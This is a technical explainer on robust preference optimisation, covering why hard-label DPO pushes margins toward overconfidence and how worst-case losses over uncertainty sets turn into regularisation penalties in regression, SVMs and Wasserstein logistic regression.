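# Robust preference optimisation as a penalty on overconfidence

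## Preference data, direct preference optimisation and overconfidence

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust a model using comparisons between responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and a dataset contains thousands of these judgements. Robust preference optimisation is the variant for datasets in which some judgements are weak or unreliable.

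Suppose ten annotators compare two responses and six prefer the first. A model that matched the vote would give the first response a 60% chance of winning a comparison. Even 60% may be too confident, because if the wider population were evenly split, a sample of ten would still produce six or more votes for the first response about 38% of the time. But many developers keep only the majority verdict, and the usual training loss then pushes the model towards certainty on this pair, just as it would if all ten had agreed.

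The *preference strength*, written $q$, is the estimated probability that the first of two responses is preferred. Here $q$ is 0.6, which is a weak signal because it is close to 0.5. A *soft label* records this probability, whereas a *hard label* records only which response is preferred, setting $q$ to 1 or 0.

### From comparisons to a loss

Most methods for learning from comparisons start from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two rewards fixes the probability of a preference:

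$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any real number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.405 gives 0.6, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs $r$, to the recorded choices. They then train the language model $\pi$ to produce responses with high reward while staying close to a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually $\pi$ as it was before this stage. The second stage maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses under $\pi$ has moved from the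 reference. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly this movement is penalised.

The separate reward model turns out to be dispensable, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed. Their starting point is the known solution of the second stage: the best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

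$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can easily compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the *margin*:

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right].$$

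Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model with the margin $m$, and takes $\sigma(m)$ as the model's preference probability. Training starts from the reference model, so every margin starts at zero and every preference probability starts at 0.5.

Each pair then has two possible losses, one for each verdict:

$$\ell_1 = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \ell_{-1} = -\log\sigma(-m).$$

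The first loss applies when $y_1$ is labelled the winner, and the second when $y_2$ is. The DPO loss is the average of the matching loss over the dataset. Many papers always write the winner first, which is harmless with hard labels. Soft labels need an order that does not depend on which response won, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests ordering the two responses by a hash of their text.

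The two losses differ by exactly the margin. Since $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = (1+e^{m})/(1+e^{-m}) = e^{m}$, taking logarithms gives

$$\ell_{-1}-\ell_1 = m.$$

At a margin of 2, for instance, the loss is 0.127 if the verdict favours the first response and 2.127 if it favours the second. A model with a large margin therefore incurs a large loss if the label is wrong, and this loss grows in step with the margin.

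### Margins under hard and soft labels

With a soft label, the loss on a pair is the average of the two losses, weighted by the preference strength. The identity simplifies it:

$$q\,\ell_1+(1-q)\,\ell_{-1} = \ell_1 + (1-q)\,m.$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-q$. Training therefore raises the margin while the model's preference probability lies below $q$ and lowers it once the probability lies above. For any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 there is a single best margin,

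$$m^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is the log-odds of the preference. For the pair with six votes out of ten it is $\log 1.5$, or 0.405. A hard label removes this resting point. With $q=1$ the derivative becomes $\sigma(m)-1$, which is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss.

| Margin | Model's preference probability | Loss with hard label ($q=1$) | Loss with soft label ($q=0.6$) |
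|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.927 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.850 |

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state the same result for a whole population of comparisons: the predictor with the lowest expected loss equals the log-odds of the true preference on almost every pair and is infinite where the preference is certain.

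Hard labels don't cause this problem if the dataset keeps all ten votes as separate training examples, because six copies of $\ell_1$ and four of $\ell_{-1}$ average to the soft-label loss at $q=0.6$. The margin runs away only if a pair appears with just one verdict and the model is flexible enough to fit that pair on its own. Language models have enough parameters to do this, but the pairs share those parameters, so fitting one verdict also shifts the margins of similar pairs whose labels may point the other way.

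Training time also limits the growth of the margin $m$. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive weights a pair by $\sigma(-m)$ when the first response is labelled as preferred. This weight falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.01 when the margin reaches 4.6. If gradient descent acted on the margin directly, the margin would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Even when the best margin under the loss is infinite, the margin that a training run reaches therefore also depends on when the run stops.

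Even with soft labels, the model may be unable to reach the best margin on every pair. Margins are differences of scores, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C, as Wills and colleagues stress. Suppose that annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.6. The odds multiply to 2.25, so the Bradley–Terry model requires a probability of 0.69 for A over C. If the true probability is also 0.6, the ranking is consistent, but no set of scores fits all three probabilities, whatever the size of the model.

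### Loss of restraint towards the reference model

RLHF and DPO both rely on $\beta$ to hold the trained model near the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this fails when preferences are close to deterministic. They show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, both methods maximise the average log-odds of being preferred, minus a KL penalty weighted by $\beta$. Log-odds have no upper bound, and moving a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9933 raises them as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.6. At a probability of 1 they are infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect at any finite $\beta$.

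Two responses are enough to see it. If the model can fit the pair exactly, setting the margin to its best value gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model produces each response half the time and $\beta$ is 10, a very strong restraint, the trained model produces the first response 53% of the time with $q=0.8$ and 61% of the time with $q=0.99$. With $q=1$, it produces the first response 100% of the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

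Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with limited data, because small samples are often unanimous even though true preferences seldom are. Their example is a response that 80% of people prefer. Three annotators will all choose it about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), and the estimated preference is then 1. With one annotator per pair, the estimate is always 0 or 1, so every pair in the dataset looks deterministic.

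They also ran small experiments. In one, the model had three possible actions and no prompts, and the dataset held one comparison for each pair of actions, with results that formed a consistent ranking. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put essentially all its probability on the top-ranked action at every strength of restraint they tried. This confirms the algebra in a setting where nothing prevents the model from fitting each comparison exactly. The experiment does not measure how far a language model drifts in an ordinary run, and they leave tests on language models to future work. Their proposed remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, which is bounded.

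RLHF and DPO share an optimum in theory, so the theory does not explain why RLHF should suffer less. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers regularise the reward model and never fit it to the infinite rewards that hard labels imply, and that this underfitting also restrains the language model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this benefit. The argument is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

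### Which confidence is at stake

*Overconfidence* here means a margin larger in size than the preference evidence warrants. The margin measures change relative to the reference model, so a positive margin means that training has raised the probability of the first response relative to the second. Wills and colleagues point out that the second response may still be more probable than the first, and that both may have become less probable than they were. With $\beta$ at 0.1, even a margin of 0.405 means that the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

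Confidence in a factual answer is a different quantity, although the two may have a common cause. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They counted wrong answers to which a model gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base models produced between 38 and 104 of these confident errors, and the tuned versions between 560 and 2,061. Tuning includes supervised training as well as preference optimisation, so this comparison alone doesn't show that DPO is responsible. In a more direct test, they trained Mistral-7B for several epochs with a bound on the growth of the DPO margin, and confident errors fell by up to 35.3% relative to standard DPO. This is some evidence that unbounded margin growth affects how a model answers questions, though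 it comes from one model and one kind of bound.

### Why a preference signal is weak

A value of $q$ near 0.5 can arise because people disagree or because the measurement is poor. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the true preference probability as the share of people who would choose the first response, so all the randomness comes from who is asked. If 60% of people prefer the first response, then 0.6 is the correct probability and 0.405 the correct margin, and collecting more votes would not change either. If the measurement is poor, 0.6 is only an estimate, and the true value might be 0.5 or 0.8.

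Real disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets that kept the individual votes. After they set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and classified the reasons. Differences over how long or detailed a response should be contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other on these classifications (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.6). Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the minority voters had simply made mistakes.

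In the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models and measured the average probability each model gave to the response it favoured. A model trained on majority verdicts averaged 0.79 on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and still averaged 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58, but the models still treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones. Keeping all the votes evidently helps less than the algebra for a single pair suggests, perhaps because a model has to predict from the text alone which pairs will divide people.

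Preference data also contain measurement error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. It cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate held for choices between two responses, and errors were independent, an annotator would record the wrong choice about 15% of the time. A unanimous population would then have a measured preference of about 0.85, and only about one in twenty samples of ten votes would be as close as six to four.

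Some judgements are hard for anyone to make well. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) train a model to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in which staff can call only a limited number of women each week. The annotator, a language model, receives an instruction such as to favour older individuals and must decide which of two reward functions serves it better. The answer depends on the calling policy each function would eventually produce, which the annotator has to guess.

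Collecting more votes does not make people agree or correct an annotator's constant bias, but it does reduce sampling error. For a preference near 0.6, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.15 with ten votes and 0.05 with a hundred. A companion paper, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), therefore goes too far in holding that more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about preferences. A well-measured split of opinion needs only an accurate soft label, but if the split is badly measured, it is unclear which soft label to use.

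### Regularisation and robust optimisation

One response to overconfidence is *regularisation*, in which the developer adds to the loss a term that grows with something undesirable, such as the size of the margin. Training then balances fitting the data closely against keeping that term small. The KL term in RLHF is an example.

*Robust optimisation* trains a model to allow for errors in its data. The developer specifies an *uncertainty set* of values that the data might really have had, and minimises the model's largest loss over that set rather than the *nominal loss*, which is the ordinary loss computed as if the data were exactly right. For the pair with six votes out of ten, the set might contain every $q$ from 0.5 to 0.7. The *radius* $\rho$ controls the size of the set. At zero, the set contains only the recorded value, and a larger radius admits values further from it. When the members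 of the set are probability distributions, the method is called *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). This includes uncertainty about $q$, because $q$ defines a probability distribution over two verdicts.

Regularisation and robust optimisation might coincide here because the two label losses differ by exactly the margin $m$. Shifting $q$ against the model's preference therefore raises the expected loss by the size of the shift times $|m|$, which is the form a penalty on confidence would take.

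## How a worst-case loss becomes a penalty, and when it does not

Long before anyone trained language models on preferences, researchers found that worst-case losses can become penalties in linear regression and classification. The derivation takes a few lines in those settings, and small changes to the uncertainty set can invalidate it.

### The procedure and three grades of equivalence

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model, $\hat P$ for the recorded data, $L(\theta;\hat P)$ for the nominal loss and $\mathcal U_\rho$ for an uncertainty set of radius $\rho$ around the recorded data. The derivation starts by holding $\theta$ fixed and finding the largest loss this one model can incur over the set:

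$$W_\rho(\theta)=\max_{P\in\mathcal U_\rho}L(\theta;P).$$

Subtracting the nominal loss from the worst-case loss gives the penalty, $R_\rho(\theta)=W_\rho(\theta)-L(\theta;\hat P)$. The last step is to look for a formula for $R_\rho$ that does not require searching over the set.

The model has to stay fixed during the search for the worst data, because which data are worst depends on the model. If a preference probability may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the worst value is 0.5 for a model with a positive margin and 0.7 for a model with a negative one. Finding the worst data once and then training on them would therefore solve a different problem.

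Some remainder $R_\rho$ exists for any uncertainty set, so saying that robust training adds a penalty means little without a formula for that penalty. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, require the penalty to depend only on the model's coefficients. A looser standard also allows formulas that involve the data, such as the variance of the losses, which are still easy to compute but change with the data.

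Even when a formula exists, "equivalent" can mean three things. The strongest is an *identity*, in which the worst-case loss equals the nominal loss plus the stated penalty for every $\theta$. The two objectives are then the same function, with the same gradients wherever these exist, so training on either one gives the same model even if the run stops early.

A weaker relation is *equivalence after remapping*, in which the two objectives differ but have the same minimisers once the constant in front of the penalty is adjusted. The right constant usually depends on the data, so a developer can't determine it from the radius alone. The equivalence also holds only for fully optimised models.

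The weakest is a *small-radius approximation*, whose error shrinks faster than the penalty as $\rho$ approaches zero. This limit does not determine how small $\rho$ must be for the approximation to be accurate for a particular model.

### Least squares with errors in the features

In linear regression, $y$ is a list of $n$ observed outcomes and $X$ is a matrix with one row per observation and one column per feature. The coefficients $b$ produce the predictions $Xb$, and least squares chooses $b$ to minimise the length of the residual vector, $\|y-Xb\|$. Suppose that the features contain errors, so that the true matrix is $X+D$ for some unknown $D$. The uncertainty set contains every $D$ whose Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most $\lambda$. Bertsimas and Copenhaver credit Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret, writing in 1997, with the first study of this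 problem. Its solution is an identity:

$$\max_{\|D\|_F\le\lambda}\|y-(X+D)b\| = \|y-Xb\|+\lambda\|b\|.$$

To prove it, write $z=y-Xb$ for the residual. The triangle inequality gives

$$\|z-Db\|\le\|z\|+\|Db\|\le\|z\|+\|D\|_F\,\|b\|\le\|z\|+\lambda\|b\|,$$

so no matrix in the set can do more damage than the formula claims. It remains to find one that does exactly this much. If $z$ and $b$ are both non-zero, take

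$$D=-\lambda\,\frac{z\,b^{\top}}{\|z\|\,\|b\|}.$$

This matrix has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single vector), and its Frobenius norm is $\lambda$. Multiplying it by $b$ gives $-\lambda\|b\|\,z/\|z\|$, which points opposite to the residual. Subtracting this product therefore lengthens the residual by $\lambda\|b\|$ without changing its direction. If $z$ is zero, any unit vector can replace $z/\|z\|$, and if $b$ is zero, errors in the features have no effect.

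For a numerical check, let $X$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, with $y=(7,7)$, $b=(3,4)$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The residual is $(4,3)$, which has length 5, and $b$ also has length 5, so the formula predicts a worst case of 7.5. The matrix above is

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}-0.24&-0.32\\-0.18&-0.24\end{pmatrix}.$$

With these errors the predictions fall from $(3,4)$ to $(1,2.5)$. The new residual is $(6,4.5)$, whose length is 7.5.

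Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove the same identity for any norm $g$ of the residuals and any norm $h$ of the coefficients, not just Euclidean length, provided that the uncertainty set contains exactly the matrices $D$ with $g(Dv)\le\lambda\,h(v)$ for every vector $v$. The penalty is then $\lambda h(b)$, so a developer can start from a penalty and work out which errors it guards against.

Different beliefs about the errors can lead to the same training objective, so we cannot always recover the belief from the penalty. With Euclidean residuals, for example, the penalty is $\lambda\|b\|$ whether we bound the Frobenius norm of $D$, its largest singular value, or the sum of its singular values. The worst-case $D$ has rank one, so it has only one non-zero singular value and all three norms are equal.

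### Why this is not ridge regression with the same constant

Ridge regression minimises $\|y-Xb\|^2+\mu\|b\|^2$, which looks like the robust problem with squares added. Squaring the robust objective gives something else:

$$\big(\|z\|+\lambda\|b\|\big)^2=\|z\|^2+2\lambda\|z\|\,\|b\|+\lambda^2\|b\|^2.$$

The middle term depends on the size of the residual, and it changes how strongly the penalty pulls on $b$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $X^{\top}z=\mu b$ for ridge regression and $X^{\top}z=\lambda(\|z\|/\|b\|)\,b$ for the robust problem. The two solutions coincide if

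$$\mu=\lambda\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|b\|},$$

with $z$ and $b$ taken at the solution. This is equivalence after remapping, and nobody knows the right $\mu$ before solving the problem.

Suppose a single feature equals 1 in each of two observations, and the outcomes are 1 and 3. Ordinary least squares gives a coefficient of 2. The robust problem with $\lambda=1$ gives 1, while ridge regression gives 1.33 with $\mu=1$ and needs $\mu=2$ to reach 1. If the outcomes are instead 0 and 4, the data are noisier but the mean is unchanged, so ridge regression returns the same coefficients. The robust coefficient at $\lambda=1$ drops to zero, which ridge regression cannot match at any finite $\mu$. Bertsimas and Copenhaver follow the usual convention of ignoring this difference. That is harmless if a developer tunes the constant by trial, but not if the constant is supposed to equal a measured error in the features.

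### Lasso and support-vector machines

A different limit on the errors produces the penalty of the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Suppose that each column of $D$ has length at most $\lambda$, so that every feature carries its own measurement error. Then $Db$ is a sum of columns weighted by the coefficients, and its length is at most $\lambda\sum_j|b_j|$. If every column points along the residual, with a sign opposite to that of its coefficient, the errors reach this bound. The worst case is therefore

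$$\|y-Xb\|+\lambda\|b\|_1,\qquad \|b\|_1=\sum_j|b_j|.$$

In the example with $b=(3,4)$ and $\lambda=0.5$, this is 8.5 instead of 7.5, because both columns can each be wrong by 0.5 at the same time. The standard lasso squares the residual term, so it also matches only after remapping.

Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor published the result in 2010. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) recounts it, along with its consequence that the zeros in a lasso solution follow from robustness. At a minimum, the coefficient of feature $x_j$ stays at zero if $|x_j^{\top}z|/\|z\|\le\lambda$. Under the same condition, an error of length at most $\lambda$ could account for the feature's entire correlation with the residual $z$. The lasso therefore drops a feature whose apparent usefulness might be due to measurement error.

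Both kinds of error can occur together. If one part of $D$ obeys the column limit $\lambda$ and another has Frobenius norm at most $\mu$, the penalty is $\lambda\|b\|_1+\mu\|b\|$, a form of the elastic net. Bertsimas and Copenhaver limit each entry of the matrix in this example, but the example needs a limit on each column. Limiting each entry gives a different problem, as a later example in their paper implies.

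Xu, Caramanis and Mannor also derived norm penalties from robust problems for support-vector machines, which are classifiers for labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The *score* of an example, $s_i=y_i\,b^{\top}x_i$, is positive when the classifier is right and large when it is confidently right. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-s_i)$, is zero once the score reaches 1. If the feature vectors can move by a total distance of at most $\rho$, shared among all the examples, the summed loss rises by at most $\rho\|b\|$, because a movement of length $\delta$ lowers a score by at most $\delta\|b\|$. The loss rises by exactly $\rho\|b\|$ when one example with a score of 1 or less moves the whole distance in the direction that lowers its score fastest.

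If no linear classifier separates the two classes, every $b$ leaves at least one example with positive loss, and the penalty $\rho\|b\|$ is exact. If the data are separable, the penalty can be too large. For example, if the only example has a score of 3 and $\|b\|=1$, a movement of 1 lowers the score to 2 and the loss stays at zero, but the penalty is 1.

### Reweighting the examples

Uncertainty may also concern how often each kind of example occurs. Let the current model have losses $L_1,\dots,L_n$ on the training examples, with mean $\bar L$ and variance $V=\frac1n\sum_i(L_i-\bar L)^2$. Nominal training gives each example a weight of $1/n$. A chi-squared ball admits every set of weights $p_i$ that are non-negative, sum to one and satisfy

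$$n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(p_i-\frac1n\Big)^2\le\rho.$$

The weight changes $p_i-1/n$ sum to zero, so subtracting $\bar L$ from every loss does not alter the rise in the expected loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the product of the two lengths, then gives

$$\sum_i\Big(p_i-\frac1n\Big)(L_i-\bar L)\le\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}}\,\sqrt{nV}=\sqrt{\rho V}.$$

Equality requires the weight changes to be proportional to the deviations of the losses:

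$$p_i=\frac1n\left[1+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{V}}\,(L_i-\bar L)\right].$$

If none of these weights is negative, the worst-case loss is exactly $\bar L+\sqrt{\rho V}$. The smallest loss has the smallest weight, so the condition is $\rho\le V/(\bar L-L_{\min})^2$. Some definitions of the divergence include a factor of one half, which changes the penalty to $\sqrt{2\rho V}$.

Four examples with losses 0, 1, 1 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, so the identity holds up to $\rho=0.5$. At that radius the worst-case weights are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the expected loss is 1.5, matching the formula. At $\rho=1$ the formula gives 1.707, but only with a weight of about $-0.10$ on the first example. With non-negative weights, the worst-case expected loss is 1.667. At $\rho=3$ the formula gives 2.22, which is more than the largest loss in the data.

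A negative weight distorts training as well as the size of the penalty. The derivative of $\bar L+\sqrt{\rho V}$ with respect to $L_i$ is the weight in the formula above. Where that weight is negative, gradient descent on the formula pushes up the loss on an example the model handles well, because this narrows the spread of the losses. Raising an example's loss never lowers the true worst-case loss, so a developer who adds a variance penalty with a large constant is no longer solving the robust problem.

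The proof uses only the list of losses, so it does not depend on the form of the model that produced them. The expected loss is linear in the weights whether the model is a regression with two coefficients or a neural network with billions of parameters. The identity therefore holds even in settings where the analysis of feature errors does not.

Other sets of weights lead to other measures of spread. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study the penalty as the radius approaches zero. They call its leading coefficient the *worst-case sensitivity*, since it measures how fast the expected cost rises under the most damaging small change to the distribution. For smooth divergences, such as chi-squared and KL, this coefficient is the standard deviation of the cost, up to a constant that depends on the divergence's scaling, and the penalty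 grows with the square root of the radius. For total variation, which measures how much probability moves, the coefficient is the largest cost minus the smallest, and the penalty grows in proportion to the radius.

For the four losses above, the worst case in a KL ball of radius 0.26 raises the mean by about 0.50, and the approximation $\sqrt{2\rho V}$ gives 0.51. Under total variation, moving a probability of 0.1 from the example with loss 0 to the example with loss 2 raises the mean by 0.2. The rise is exactly twice the probability moved until the example with loss 0 has no probability left, at 0.25, after which the mean rises more slowly.

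Gotoh and colleagues conclude from this that choosing an uncertainty set means choosing which measure of spread to control. The standard deviation depends on all the losses, whereas the range depends only on the largest and smallest, so one mislabelled example can determine it. Their approximation holds for each fixed model as the radius shrinks, but it is not guaranteed to be equally accurate for every model produced during training.

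### Moving the examples: Wasserstein logistic regression

A chi-squared ball only redistributes weight among examples already in the data, while a Wasserstein ball also allows new examples. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that if the loss never changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance, then a Wasserstein error of at most $\rho$ changes the expected loss by at most $K\rho$. This bound becomes a penalty only if allowed movements can raise the expected loss by amounts arbitrarily close to $K\rho$.

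Logistic regression meets this condition if the labels are fixed. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$, where $s_i$ is the score as before. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, showed that the worst-case loss is then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\log(1+e^{-s_i})+\rho\|b\|_*,$$

where $\|b\|_*$, the dual norm, is the largest change in $b^{\top}x$ per unit of movement in $x$. For Euclidean distance it is the ordinary length of $b$.

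The norm penalty is exact because the worst case can move a tiny share of the probability a very long way. The logistic loss is nearly flat for confidently correct predictions, and its slope approaches 1 only for very wrong ones, so such moves raise the expected loss the most. For a single example with a score of 2, $\|b\|_*=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, moving 1% of the probability a distance of 50 raises the expected loss by 0.479. Moving smaller shares further brings the rise arbitrarily close to the penalty of 0.5, though it never reaches it. The penalty therefore guards against feature vectors that may lie far outside any real dataset.

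Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, extend the identity to other linear predictors, including those with hinge loss, without requiring the loss to be convex. Their theorem assumes that the loss's slope approaches its largest value in both directions. Neither the hinge nor the logistic loss satisfies this assumption, but the proof needs it to hold in only one direction.

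Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also let labels flip, at a cost of $\kappa$ per unit of probability. Flipping the label of an example changes its loss by exactly its score $s_i$, for the same reason that the two DPO losses differ by the margin. The penalty becomes

$$\min_{\gamma\ge\|b\|_*}\left\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,s_i-\gamma\kappa)\right\}.$$

An infinite $\kappa$ removes the sum and restores the norm penalty. With a finite $\kappa$ the problem is still convex and efficiently solvable, but the penalty is no longer just a norm of $b$. The sum penalises the model for examples on which it is right and very confident, because reversing those labels would increase the loss most.

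Suppose four examples have scores of 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, with $\|b\|_*=1$, $\kappa=2$ and $\rho=0.1$. Moving features raises the loss by at most 1 per unit of cost, while flipping the label of the most confident example raises it by $5/2=2.5$ per unit. The worst case therefore uses the whole budget to flip that label on 0.05 of the probability mass. The resulting penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.1 from the norm formula. For budgets up to $\kappa/n$, the penalty is $\rho$ times the larger of $\|b\|_*$ and $\max_i s_i/\kappa$. With a larger budget, the most confident example's label is flipped on all of its probability mass, and the rest of the budget goes to the next most confident example.

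Setting $\kappa$ to infinity means assuming that the features determine the label and that every recorded label is correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider this assumption untenable in most applications, and it cannot hold for preference data because annotators disagree. Dropping it made computation slower but still manageable. On 1,000 examples, their solver took 9.2 seconds when labels could flip and 4.2 seconds for ordinary regularised regression.

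### Mismatched norms

Identities for feature errors depend on a match between the loss and the uncertainty set. Suppose that every entry of $X$ may be wrong by up to $\lambda$, independently of the others, while the loss is still the Euclidean length of the residual. Each prediction can then shift by up to $\lambda\|b\|_1$ in whichever direction hurts, so the worst case is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|z_i|+\lambda\|b\|_1\big)^2}.$$

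This formula is usable, but it isn't the nominal loss plus a function of $b$. With $b=(3,4)$ and $\lambda=0.5$, each residual can grow by 3.5. Residuals of 4 and 3 give a worst case of 9.92, while residuals of 5 and 0 give 9.19. The nominal loss is 5 in both cases and the coefficients are the same, so no function of $b$ alone can account for the difference.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the true penalty in this case lies between $\lambda\|b\|_1$ and $\sqrt n\,\lambda\|b\|_1$. With 10,000 observations, the upper limit is a hundred times the lower one, so the radius is a poor guide to the penalty constant. They also identify which combinations give an exact norm penalty. In the table, the $r$-norm of the residuals is $(\sum_i|z_i|^r)^{1/r}$, so $r=1$ gives the sum of the absolute errors, $r=2$ the Euclidean length and $r=\infty$ the largest absolute error. The results assume at least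 two observations.

| Limit on the feature errors | Values of $r$ for which the norm penalty is exact |
|---|---|
| The $t$-norm of all entries of $D$ together is at most $\lambda$ | 1, $t$ and $\infty$ |
| A norm of the singular values of $D$ is at most $\lambda$ | 1, 2 and $\infty$ |
| The $t$-norm of each row of $D$ is at most $\lambda$ | 1 and $\infty$ |

Changing the constant does not always make the robust and penalised problems agree. Bertsimas and Copenhaver state that the two problems can have no solution in common at any setting of either constant, but their printed example does not show this. The example has a single coefficient, and they give its robust solution as 3/5 at every radius $\lambda$. The correct solution is $(3-\lambda)/(5+\lambda^2)$ for $\lambda$ below 3, and the penalised problem gives the same values as its constant varies.

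With two coefficients, a robust solution can exist that no penalty constant reproduces. Take three observations with features $(4,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$ and outcomes 5, 3 and 5, and let every entry of the feature matrix be wrong by up to 1. The worst-case loss has its unique minimum at $b=(1,1)$, where the residuals are 1, 1 and 4. If a solution under the penalty $\mu\|b\|_1$ has two positive coefficients, both feature columns must have the same inner product with its residuals. At $(1,1)$ the inner products are 4 and 6, so $(1,1)$ is not a solution for any $\mu$.

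### Discrete and bounded features

The Wasserstein identity requires that features can move any distance in any direction, which a feature limited to 0 or 1 cannot do. Suppose a logistic regression has one such feature, with a coefficient of 1, and a single example with feature value 1 and label $+1$. The only move that raises the loss takes the feature to 0, a distance of 1, and increases the loss from 0.313 to 0.693. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves a tenth of the probability, so the true penalty is 0.038, whereas the norm formula gives 0.1. If the feature had been 0 instead, the only possible move would lower the loss, so the true penalty would be zero.

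The norm penalty is still an upper bound in such cases, so training with it is cautious, but it may protect against data that cannot occur. A continuous feature with a limited range causes the same problem. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) cites separate work on logistic regression with mixed continuous and discrete features (Selvi and co-authors, 2022) and a generalisation (Belbasi and co-authors, 2023).

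### Smooth losses and neural networks

For a nonlinear model, the effect of moving an example depends on where the example is, so a single norm of the parameters cannot describe it. Gao and colleagues show that, for a broad class of smooth losses, the worst-case loss over a small Wasserstein ball is approximately the nominal loss plus $\rho$ times an average size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. This gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as an example moves. The average is a root mean square for the type-2 Wasserstein distance, which squares the distances moved, and an ordinary mean for the type-$\infty$ distance, which caps how far any example can move.

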